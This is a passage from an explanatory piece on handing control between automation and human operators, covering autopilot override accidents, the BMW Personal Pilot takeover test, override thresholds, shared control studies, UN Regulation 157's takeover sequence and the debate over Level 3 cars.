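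A pilot might reasonably expect a hard push on the column to override the autopilot. On the L-1011, it would have ended an altitude hold. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission noted that manufacturers still differed in how their autopilots responded to an override, and it proposed work towards a common standard. Airbus had already issued a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed or pulled the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. But Airbus had only recommended the change, and the airline had not yet installed it on the accident aircraft. After the accident, the French authorities gave operators 24 months to make the change, while the FAA gave American operators 60 days.

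The first officer could tell from the strong resistance in the column that something was opposing him, but not that the autopilot was moving the stabiliser further and further against him. Letting go would have ended the conflict if the force had been temporary, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had put it, even after the autopilot disconnected. Any automation that keeps correcting for an error can build up opposition in this way while an operator holds it away from its target. The designer should make it stop accumulating corrections as soon as the operator overrides it.

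### What the aviation rules now require

Both accidents involved pressure on a control column, but making the column more sensitive would have helped one crew and might have made the other accident more likely. The current US rule for new airliner designs, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online federal code, avoids prescribing a force. It requires:

- a quick disconnect control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel, and one for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers;
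- a distinct warning, with both light and sound, after the autopilot disconnects;
- an indication of the current mode, including any reversion to another mode, which the position of a switch cannot provide;
- no hazard from the autopilot when the crew applies an override force.

The last requirement directly addresses flight 140. It allows the autopilot to disconnect or stay engaged, provided that the pilot's force does not lead to danger. To check this, the FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), includes evaluating the pitch trim during an override. *SE032*, an industry safety document, is more specific and recommends that autopilots yield to significant force, for example by disconnecting. The American rule for large helicopters, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, likewise requires that one pilot be able to overpower the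 autopilot.

The rule covers Flight 401 less fully. The L-1011's engage lever would no longer count as an indication of the mode, but the rule requires a sound only when the autopilot disconnects, and this one stayed engaged. For the loss of a single function, the rule requires only an indication. The designer still has to decide whether to add a sound for a change that leaves neither the crew nor the autopilot holding the altitude, and almost certainly should add one.

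The rule dates from 2006. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reported that it applied to future designs, so older aircraft did not have to meet it.

### The BMW that would not accelerate

The third kind of failure is an override that the automation ignores. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a road test that TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran near Düsseldorf. The car was a BMW 740d with Personal Pilot, a Level 3 mode for motorway queues at up to 60 km/h.

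The mode had been active for only a few seconds when the traffic ahead sped up and the car prompted the driver to take over. The gap in front was growing and the car was well placed in its lane, so the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. "I couldn't press the throttle, it would not accelerate?" he said. His hands were touching the steering wheel too lightly for the car to detect that he was holding it. Once he gripped it firmly, the accelerator worked and he drove off.

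The car behaved as its manual describes. A driver can leave Personal Pilot by pressing its button, braking, accelerating or steering, but only while holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues trace this to UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping at Level 3. They report that paragraphs 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2 allow the accelerator to deactivate the system only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. According to its introduction, the driver can always override the system, and the driver near Düsseldorf could have done so throughout, but he did not know how.

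The condition is reasonable because a Level 3 driver may be reading, with no hands on the wheel. If the driver's foot slipped onto the accelerator and switched the automation off, the car would speed up with nobody steering. But a driver who means to take over may naturally press the accelerator, and under this rule that is only half of what is needed to switch the automation off.

Other drivers in the test took over without trouble, because they had no urgent need for a pedal and simply took the wheel. The problem therefore depends on the situation, and a test in steady traffic could miss it. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could respond to the pedal with a spoken or audible prompt to grip the wheel. That would keep the safeguard and tell the driver what was missing. (How much warning the driver should get before a takeover is a separate problem.)

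Another option is to let the driver control the speed with the accelerator while the car keeps steering and prompts the driver to hold the wheel. This partial override would add a mixed mode, and the car would have to stop the driver from accelerating into the vehicle ahead or beyond the speed at which it can steer safely. Drivers might still find it easier to understand than an accelerator that does nothing.

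The car's manual did not make clear which mode would follow Personal Pilot, and the testers found out only by driving that the car returned to manual mode. Letting go of the wheel can also be a command. The car's hands-off version of Level 2 starts when the display shows that it is ready and the driver releases the wheel, but the testers had expected from the manual that it would start by itself. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and in force since September 2024, sets international rules specifically for Level 2 systems.

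### Choosing a threshold

All three cases depend on how the automation distinguishes deliberate inputs from accidental ones. The simplest method is to yield only to forces above a threshold.

A made-up example shows why no threshold is perfect. Suppose that accidental steering inputs average 1 newton-metre (Nm), a measure of twisting force, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Deliberate inputs average 4 Nm with a standard deviation of 1. Both follow the normal bell curve. A threshold of 2 Nm is then two standard deviations above the average accidental input and two below the average deliberate one, so it errs equally often in both directions:

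| Threshold (invented figures) | Accidental inputs that cause an override | Deliberate inputs that the car misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Nm | 15.9% | 0.6% |
| 2 Nm | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 Nm | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 3 Nm | 0.003% | 15.9% |

Drivers probably nudge the wheel by accident far more often than they override it deliberately, so equal error percentages would produce many more accidental overrides than missed ones. Suppose there are 50 accidental inputs for every deliberate one. Over 1,000 deliberate attempts, a threshold of 2 Nm would produce 977 intended overrides and about 1,140 accidental ones, so more than half of all overrides would be mistakes. A threshold of 2.5 Nm would produce 933 intended overrides and only about 67 accidental ones.

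If *r* is the number of accidental inputs for each deliberate one, then the number of errors for each deliberate attempt at a threshold *T* is

*r* × P(accidental input > *T*) + P(deliberate input < *T*)

With these bell curves, the total is smallest when *T* = √((12 + 2 ln(2*r*)) / 3). For *r* = 50, *T* is about 2.66 Nm. If an accidental override does more harm than a missed input, the designer can multiply *r* by the ratio of the harms, which raises the threshold.

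The best threshold also depends on what has just happened. After a takeover request, a push on the wheel is probably deliberate. If there were five deliberate inputs for every accidental one, *r* would be 0.2 and the best threshold would fall to about 1.84 Nm. Keeping the same threshold after a request as before it ignores useful evidence. Pressing the accelerator to the floor just after a request is also unlikely to be an accident.

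The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A driver whose steering input has no effect will usually push harder, so a missed override may cause a delay of only a fraction of a second, although that can matter in an emergency. An accidental override can last for minutes if nobody notices it, as on flight 401. This favours a fairly high threshold, as long as pushing harder works. Pushing harder did not help on the BMW, where the driver had already pressed the pedal as far as it would go and the system required something else.

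Requiring two inputs, such as pressing a pedal and gripping the wheel, reduces accidental overrides but makes the car more likely to miss real ones. If a driver who means to take over satisfies each condition 95% of the time, independently, the car will miss almost 10% of attempts. A designer could instead require a single input to last for a moment, which filters out accidental bumps but delays every real override.

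Whatever the rule, the automation can tell the operator when an input falls just short. With the invented figures, it could display "Steer harder to take over" after a push of between 1.5 and 3 Nm, and it could signal any override with a sound and the name of the new mode. The errors would be just as frequent, but the operator would have a chance to correct them.

### The horse and the rider

With a threshold, control passes from one side to the other in an instant. Shared control makes an intervention more gradual, because the person can feel through the stick or wheel what the automation is doing, and the automation can measure the person's force. Researchers at NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) modeled this on horse riding. A rider can read a map while the horse avoids the trees. The rider can feel through the reins and saddle where the horse is going, and shortens the reins to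 take over.

Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, proposed an aircraft that works this way. Existing airliners have separate controls for flying by hand, setting targets and programming the route, and a pilot may use all three at once. The proposed aircraft replaces these with a single stick and a speed lever that can both push back, and the pilot uses them at every level of automation.

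With "tight reins", the pilot flies and the automation moves the stick only if it detects a serious conflict, such as with another aircraft. With "loose reins", the automation performs a task such as a landing, and the pilot can rest a hand on the stick to feel its commands. A light push adjusts the task, for example by moving the touchdown point. A sustained, firm push switches to tight reins. The stick feels different in the two modes, so a pilot who overrides the automation immediately feels the mode change.

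The automation can resist a pilot who steers towards a hazard, but designers would limit how hard or how long it resists. Goodrich and colleagues suggest that it may be best for the resistance to fade once the pilot has clearly shown that they understand the warning and mean to continue. A brief resistance gives the pilot time to reconsider while leaving them the final decision.

This is an attractive idea, but the evidence for it in that paper is thin. A small group of prospective users found the idea acceptable in interviews and tried simple tasks, such as keeping a distance from a vehicle ahead. In some of these tasks, a person with a second stick played the part of the automation. The simulator tests of the aircraft version had not yet been run. The design also still has a threshold between the light push and the firm one. And pilots can't feel the mode through the stick if they have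 let go of it, as the crew of flight 401 might have done while they struggled with a light bulb's cover.

Combining forces does not always produce a sensible action either. *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a fork in the road where the driver steers left and the automation steers right. If the car simply adds the two forces, it may go straight ahead into whatever is between the roads. The paper proposes *arbitration*, a rapid negotiation through the controls that has to settle on one plan. If time runs out, part of the automation decides, so the designer still has to specify whether the driver or the automation prevails.

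### Shared against traded control in 24 drivers

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded control with 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and steered a car along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no pedals. The driver had to overtake nine slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming traffic. After one manual drive, each person made four drives with each type of control, in random order.

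In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied torque to the wheel all the time. In traded control, any torque from the driver above 0.2 Nm switched the automation's steering off. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second, the automation gradually took over again. Traded control was thus a momentary override with a very low threshold. In every automated drive, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

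| Measure | With shared control, compared with traded | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster | 1.33 |
| Shortest time to a collision | Longer | 0.35 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |
| Opposing forces, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the planned path | No measurable difference | 0.10 or less |

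The large difference in reaction time needs some caution because the researchers had to measure it differently in the two modes. They timed from the start of the failure until the driver's force opposed the automation's under shared control, and until the driver gained authority under traded control. They also counted takeovers differently. The time to a collision does not have this problem and favours shared control by a smaller margin. Together with the lower peak force, it suggests that drivers who were already steering could correct the car earlier and more gently.

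Drivers also rated shared control higher for safety, trust, having enough control, understanding the car and working together with it. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Drivers felt about equally responsible in both modes.

The drawback of sharing control is that the driver's and the automation's forces can conflict. The more they opposed each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Of the study's 15 predictions linking behaviour to ratings, only this one held up. Some drivers said that a force against their intention felt as if the car was taking control away, and one felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force a move. Small forces in the direction they already wanted to go had the opposite effect. The automation followed a recorded path and did not adapt to any driver, so drivers can feel understood even when the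 car is not responding to their intentions.

Traded control produced about the same average amount of conflict as shared control, and drivers described its forces as more invasive and its changes of control as abrupt. The version tested was particularly harsh, because the car took the wheel back after one second without the sounds or messages that a production car could use. George and colleagues say that neither version was state of the art, so the result does not show that shared control is better in general. The drivers were also young, mostly from the university, and knew that the automation might fail.

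Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to their performance. Those who reacted later tended to report more control, possibly because a late correction has to be larger and so feels more decisive. A manufacturer that tuned its steering only to make drivers feel in control could cause them to intervene more slowly.

In every failure in the experiment, the driver was right and the automation was wrong. George and colleagues want future studies to cover the reverse, such as when a driver starts to change lanes without seeing a car in the blind spot. Some resistance in the wheel would help that driver. But a driver swerving around a motorcycle that the car has failed to detect would meet resistance too, because the car cannot detect its own error. The force therefore has to be weak enough for an ordinary driver to overcome at once.

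## Handing control back to the operator

An operator who overrides the automation chooses the moment. In a handback the automation starts the change, often while the operator is doing something else, so it has to give notice and keep working until somebody takes over. A complete handback has six steps:

1. The automation detects a fault or a limit that it is about to reach.
2. It warns the operator.
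3. The operator puts other activities aside and works out what is going on.
4. Control passes to the operator without a jolt.
5. The display confirms the new mode.
6. If nobody responds, the automation brings the machine to a safe state.

Most of the research concerns Level 3 cars, whose drivers may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request arrives.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

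The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the whole sequence for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. (A 2026 proposal from the United Kingdom and Germany, which GlobalAutoRegs records, deals with manufacturers' safety management and not with the handback.)

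The car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", as soon as it detects a fault or an unexpected problem such as missing lane markings. If the problem is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. The car must also issue a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If it can no longer confirm that the driver is available, it first gives a separate warning, then issues a request within 15 seconds unless the driver reacts.

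| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both; switches off films and games on its own screens; keeps driving, perhaps more slowly |
| Within 4 seconds | Makes the warning more insistent and adds a signal the driver can feel |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
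| After stopping | Switches the automation off and stays where it is until the driver moves it; the driver must restart the engine to use the automation again |

The final stop is called a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. After a severe failure, the car may begin it immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. Switching off the car's screens is a sensible way to free the driver's attention, but a handheld phone can still distract the driver.

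During a request, gripping the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, which it may determine from eye or head direction. The rule on confirming the new mode is weaker, because the car may show that the automation is off just by removing the symbol or instruction from the display. It needs to make a sound only if the request did not include one. The crew of flight 401 missed a cue of this kind. A driver who has just gripped the wheel is more likely to notice the change, but displaying the word "Manual" would still be clearer than leaving the space blank.

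### Seven and ten seconds at motorway speed

A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 210 metres in 7 seconds, a common time budget in experiments, and 300 metres in 10 seconds. If nobody responds within 10 seconds and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 7.5 seconds and 113 metres to stop. A car that holds its speed during the warning must therefore issue the takeover request at least 413 metres before a motorway exit, and earlier if it is to brake more gently.

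A map can give that much notice of an exit, but the car's sensors may not detect a stopped lorry that early. For a car with a top speed of 130 km/h, the regulation requires sensors that recognise objects at least 150 metres ahead, which the car covers in just over four seconds at that speed. The regulation bases this figure on braking at 5 m/s², which stops the car in about 130 metres. The car therefore has to avoid the lorry without waiting for the driver. A takeover request only works for limits that the car can detect well in advance, or that it can cope with for ten seconds or more while the driver gets ready.

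### The first touch of the wheel

Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure it up to the driver's first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the second definition, citing studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations, possibly because reaching for the controls is largely a reflex.

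A driver who has grabbed the wheel by reflex may not know which lane the car is in, whether anything is alongside, or why the car issued a takeover request. The driver has to look around to find out, but the warning may first draw their eyes to the instruments. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Pipkorn and others in which 41% of drivers' gaze was on the road during automated driving, compared with 75% when they drove themselves. After a takeover request, the share on the instruments rose to 40% and fell below 30% only once the drivers had control. In their own simulator experiment with 34 people, Cai and colleagues found long looks at the car's tablet during automated driving, although the participants had no other task. Placing the warning near the driver's view of the road should help the driver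 look back from the screen to the road sooner.

Even a conscious input doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation, because they can swerve deliberately without checking the next lane. Researchers therefore also measure how well people drive after taking over, but they use 38 different indicators and have no agreed standard. Some indicators can mislead, since a driver who brakes hard may alarm the passengers but still do well on one common measure by keeping a comfortable distance from the obstacle ahead.

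Drivers can also take over faster but control the vehicle less well. In an experiment by Gold and others, drivers took over after 2.1 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds to respond, and after 2.9 seconds when they had 7. Takeover time alone is not enough to judge how much time drivers need, because tight time limits tend to produce overreactions and poorer control. Gold and his colleagues recommended at least 7 seconds, but found that drivers' situation awareness was low even with 7 seconds.

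### The average driver and the slow one

A meta-analysis of 520 results by Zhang and others found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the situation and what the drivers were doing. Takeovers in real cars have been faster, averaging about 1.1 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But those were probably test drivers already watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a distracted driver would take over.

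An average also hides the slow drivers, and takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a standard shape for data with a long tail, the results at 30 m/s would be:

| Driver | Time to first conscious input | Distance covered | Left from 7 seconds | Left from 10 seconds |
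|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.3 s | 130 m | 2.7 s | 5.7 s |
| Slowest in 20 | 7.8 s | 234 m | Nothing | 2.2 s |
| Slowest in 100 | 10.3 s | 308 m | Nothing | Nothing |

On this curve, about one driver in 12 given 7 seconds to take over would not start steering or braking in that time. With 10 seconds, about one in 80 would not. Drivers who did start in time would still need some of the remaining seconds to finish the manoeuvre.

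These drivers had no urgent reason to hurry, so they might be quicker in an emergency. Zhang's meta-analysis also found that people generally take over more slowly when they have more time. Even so, a time budget that works for the average driver can be too short for a sizeable minority, and a designer needs the whole distribution of takeover times to know how many.

### How much time to give

Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to the driver's expected takeover time:

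time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. Suppose the car predicts that a driver will need 3 seconds to take over and adds a buffer of 4. If the driver needs 6, only 1 second is left for the manoeuvre.

Across the experiments compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds. The total of about 8.7 seconds is less informative than it looks because in eight of the 11 experiments listed, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or an even longer one. They might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them.

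A warning can also come too early. A driver who gets a request and sees an empty road may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then decline. They based this curve on their reading of the literature and have not fitted it to data. The improvement is well supported. For longer budgets, the studies they cite mostly suggest that safety stops improving, while comfort and efficiency suffer.

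One experiment tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 acceptable as a compromise between safety and efficiency, but older people in another preferred 45 seconds to 15. A designer unsure which to choose should probably accept some inefficiency. A visible countdown would make a long budget less puzzling, because the driver could see that the request was real but not yet urgent. (The BMW in TNO's road test did not give one.)

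The right time budget also depends on speed. A study by Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. If the automation's limit is a fixed point on the road, slowing down gives the driver more time. A car that drops from 30 to 20 m/s at the start of the warning takes 15 seconds to cover 300 metres instead of 10. The gain would be smaller in practice because the car would have to slow gradually, but it does not depend on predicting anything about the driver.

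### Adapting the request to the driver

A car that could predict takeover time could warn a slow driver earlier. Traffic may be as useful for predicting it as the driver's activity. In an experiment by Körber and others, heavy traffic added about a second to takeover times compared with light traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds, and in one case drivers on the phone were slightly faster.

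Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found a similar pattern in a simulator. Each participant met two hazards, a pedestrian and a crashed vehicle, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover most. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the crash did, while the extra tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. Measurements of heart rate, skin and brain activity varied more from task to task. A longer manoeuvre may be the right response to a moving pedestrian, so it does not necessarily mean that the driver was less ready. Neither the conversation nor the memory task took drivers' eyes off the road, as a film would, so the smaller effects of these tasks do not show that distraction hardly matters.

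The evidence does not settle which sensors to use for the prediction. Liang and colleagues describe signs of visual attention as consistently validated and ready for use, but list the same signals as "emerging" in their table. They are more consistent in rating the driver's contact with the wheel and pedals as widely validated, and wearable sensors as too noisy to rely on. It might be best to design the warning for a slow driver and shorten it only when there is strong evidence that the driver will respond quickly.

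Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, looked for rules for adapting the timing and position of the takeover warning. In one simulator study, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In another, 29 people saw the warning either in their line of sight to the road or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. Participants typed text or did a visual search task until the warning came. The researchers recommend more time and a warning in the line of sight for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings, and less time and a warning on the tablet for hazards in simple surroundings.

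The second half of that advice needs more support before a carmaker adopts it. The reaction timer stopped when the driver pressed a button on the wheel, so a short time could show little more than how quickly the driver pressed it. Gomaa and colleagues also measured driving, gaze and workload, which gives their advice a broader basis than reaction time alone. But they derived the rules from comparisons of fixed settings. A car that changed its warnings from one trip to the next might also be harder for drivers to learn.

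### Several signals, and signals in stages

Operators respond faster to a warning that uses more than one sense, up to a point. In an experiment by Yoon and others, people watching a video took over after 2.42 seconds on average with a visual warning alone, and after 1.88 seconds with a visual warning and a vibration. Adding a sound as well did not shorten the time further (1.95 seconds).

Another approach is to give a gentle signal before the firm request to take over. The early signal could let drivers look up before they have to act, but only if they notice it and know what it means. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested peppermint scent as a first signal after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. An experimenter released the scent either with the sound or three seconds before it. Equipment problems left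 33 usable trials from 18 people. Participants remembered smelling the peppermint in eight of the 13 trials where it came with the sound, but in only two of the eight where it came first.

The study can't show whether releasing the scent early helped, because each arrangement used a different traffic scenario and nobody measured when the scent reached the driver. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about three seconds after it was sprayed, so a scent released early may still have reached the driver with the sound or after it. Designers timing two signals should measure when people notice them, not only when the software sends them.

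### Transferring control without a jump

Even a well-prepared operator can have trouble if the machine lurches at the moment of transfer. Process engineers usually prevent this with *bumpless transfer*. Suppose a controller keeps a tank at the right temperature by adjusting a steam valve. It is holding the valve 62% open, but the manual setting is still at 40% from its last use. Without bumpless transfer, when the operator switches to manual, the valve closes by 22 percentage points at once and the tank begins to cool.

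The remedy is to make the manual setting follow the automatic output while the controller is in automatic mode. The setting will then be 62% when control switches to manual, so the valve will stay where it is and the operator can move it from there.

Returning to automatic takes a little more arithmetic. A common type of controller calculates its output in two parts:

output = gain × error + stored term

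The error is the difference between the desired and the measured temperature. The stored term builds up from past errors, so the controller can hold the valve open even when the present error is zero. Suppose the operator has left the valve at 62%, the gain is 2 and the error is 3. The gain times the error is 6, so the stored term has to start at 56 to keep the valve at 62%. If it started at 62, the valve would jump to 68%. The jump could be much larger if the controller had kept adding up errors during manual control, when its output had no effect on the valve. Similarly, the autopilot on flight 140 kept tilting the stabiliser against the first officer.

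Bumpless transfer prevents a sudden step, but the valve may still start to move afterwards, because the controller will act to remove the remaining error of 3. An operator who does not want the valve to move can first set the desired temperature to the present one. The error is then zero, and the stored term starts at 62.

A car in a bend has the same problem. If the automation is holding the wheel at an angle and releases it before the driver has a firm grip, the wheel can move towards the centre and the car will run wide. United Nations rules allow the car to reduce its steering help gradually after a handback, so that the driver can get used to the steering load. Avoiding a handover in a bend is simpler still, when the car can detect the bend in advance.

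A sudden change in what the operator sees can be as disruptive as a jump in the controls. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset display for one person supervising up to 15 drones. In early versions, selecting a drone automatically turned the map, zoomed in and followed that drone. Pilots said this made them lose track of the rest of the fleet, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom. When a pilot takes manual control, both maps mark the drone in yellow, the text displays read "Manual", and the other drones carry on by themselves. Six experienced pilots tried the system and could supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. The study did not compare it with an older display, so the only evidence that the gentler zoom helps is the pilots' comments.

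An operator may not notice a transfer of control if nothing moves, so the smoother the transfer, the more the operator depends on a clear signal that the mode has changed.

### Air France flight 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic that night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected within seconds of each other, and the crew had no time budget for taking over. The flight controls also changed to a mode that lacked the usual protection against a stall and made the aircraft roll more sharply in response to the stick. The captain was on a rest break. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

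France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute, but the two copilots and the captain, who came back to the cockpit, never clearly identified the stall.

The crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected because a sound and a message alerted them. The computers had also detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no explicit message about it, so the pilots had to work it out from a list of the systems that had failed as a result. Other indications were misleading. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and at times it indicated a climb. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds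 and then stopped, because the measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

Just before the handback, the aircraft was flying level with suitable thrust. Holding the same pitch and thrust would have kept it safe while the crew worked out which readings were wrong, and the airline had a similar procedure. An automated system that hands over because of bad data should therefore show which data it has lost, which instruments still work, and what the operator can safely do for the next minute. A message such as "Airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and thrust" would have covered most of this. Having the automation briefly hold pitch and thrust itself might be better still, since neither requires an airspeed reading.

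The BEA also found that the copilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The accident therefore supports the half of Bainbridge's argument that the Royal Majesty case did not. The automation had done nearly all the high-altitude flying, then disconnected on a night when that flying was unusually hard. Better displays might have saved the flight, but relying on them to replace the missing practice would be a mistake.

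### Which mode should come next

Once a driver has taken over, the car could be in manual or in some form of assisted driving. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 licensed drivers what they would expect. Most lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and about half had used adaptive cruise control. The survey described several events and asked who would mainly be steering and controlling the speed afterwards. These are the percentages who said the driver:

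| Event | Steering, Level 2 | Speed, Level 2 | Steering, Level 3 | Speed, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes | 77% | 87% | 52% | 83% |
| The driver steers | 94% | 46% | 85% | 43% |
| The driver accelerates | 44% | 86% | 41% | 82% |
| The car issues a takeover request | – | – | Over 90% | Over 90% |

A takeover request was by far the clearest of these events. When drivers intervened without being asked, most expected to be responsible for whatever they had just done with their hands or feet, but they disagreed about who was responsible for the rest of the driving. Few chose "I don't know", so many drivers who were wrong about a given car would probably not realise it.

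Real cars give drivers little chance to learn a general rule about which functions switch off when they intervene. Kim and colleagues compared the owner's manuals of nine brands and found that braking switches off automatic speed control in all nine, but switches off automatic steering in only five. When the driver steers, speed control stays on in all nine, which about half of the respondents did not expect.

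The survey's introduction told people that the events could turn the automation off, which may have influenced their answers. The survey also measured expectations in a questionnaire, not behaviour on the road. On the road, some of the Gothenburg drivers expected Level 2 after a request.

The United Nations regulation requires a return to manual driving when the Level 3 mode ends. The car must not switch by itself to any other mode that continuously steers or controls the speed, although emergency braking and similar protections stay on. This matches what most people in the survey expected.

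Manual is a better default than Level 2 when Level 3 ends, provided that the car clearly shows that it is in manual and lets the driver switch on assistance afterwards. The problem that ended Level 3, such as missing lane markings, may well affect Level 2 too. If Level 2 stayed on, drivers would also learn that the car keeps steering after a request to take over, and might then respond less firmly. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving Level 2 on, because mistaking manual for Level 2 is dangerous, while a driver who makes the opposite mistake just drives with some help.

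The survey also asked how people would take over after a request, and they could choose several answers. Most (73%) would put their hands on the wheel, 55% would brake, 46% would turn the wheel and 34% would press a button. Only 4% would use the accelerator, which had no effect for the BMW driver near Düsseldorf. About 5% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel after a request. A few of them may have misread the question, but designers should still allow for a driver who presses a button and then sits back.

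### Should cars have a Level 3 at all?

Some people conclude that carmakers should skip Level 3 and build only cars that either keep the driver involved all the time or never need one. Level 3 lets drivers stop watching the road but requires them to take over within seconds, and some will be asleep, confused or too slow. More training might help a pilot, but most drivers will never practise a takeover.

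The market gives this view some support. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 for now, while driver assistance takes on more of the driving. Their decision is weak evidence about safety, though, because a carmaker can drop a feature over cost or lack of demand. Manufacturers can also pursue fully driverless systems instead, now that the United Nations has adopted rules for them, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

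Defenders of Level 3 can reply that Level 2 relies on the driver even more, as the two BlueCruise crashes showed. A Level 3 car has to detect its own limits, signal the driver to take over, keep driving for about ten seconds, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. If it does all this reliably, a driver's slow response causes an inconvenience rather than a crash.

This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the car being able to stop safely. Stopping carries little risk in a slow queue, where the traffic behind is already crawling. On a fast motorway at night, a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle like the ones the two Fords hit. United Nations rules require the car to choose the safest stopping place it can reach, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in its own. If one request in 80 went unanswered for ten seconds, as on the curve for older readers, a fleet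 that issued a million requests would begin 12,500 of these stops. Some drivers would realise what was happening as the car braked, but many of the cars would still come to a complete stop.

The case for Level 3 therefore depends on whether the car can always stop safely without its driver. A system for queues at up to 60 km/h can do this fairly easily. At 130 km/h, the car should be able to reach the hard shoulder or an emergency bay on its own, and the automation should not be available on stretches of road that have neither. Such a car is close to Level 4 where the automation is available, and the takeover request mostly saves its occupants from being stranded.

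Carmakers and regulators elsewhere are going ahead. General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun testing Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). An official of China's society of automotive engineers calls Level 3 the necessary route to a mass market (Gasgoo, 2026, *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles*), but this commercial argument does not address the objection about handback.

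China's new mandatory standard, due to take effect in July 2027, requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*). It also sets conditions for when the car must reduce the risk by itself, and requires the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. The monitoring should reduce how many takeover requests go to sleeping drivers, but an awake driver can still be slow, so the car's own ability to stop safely matters more.

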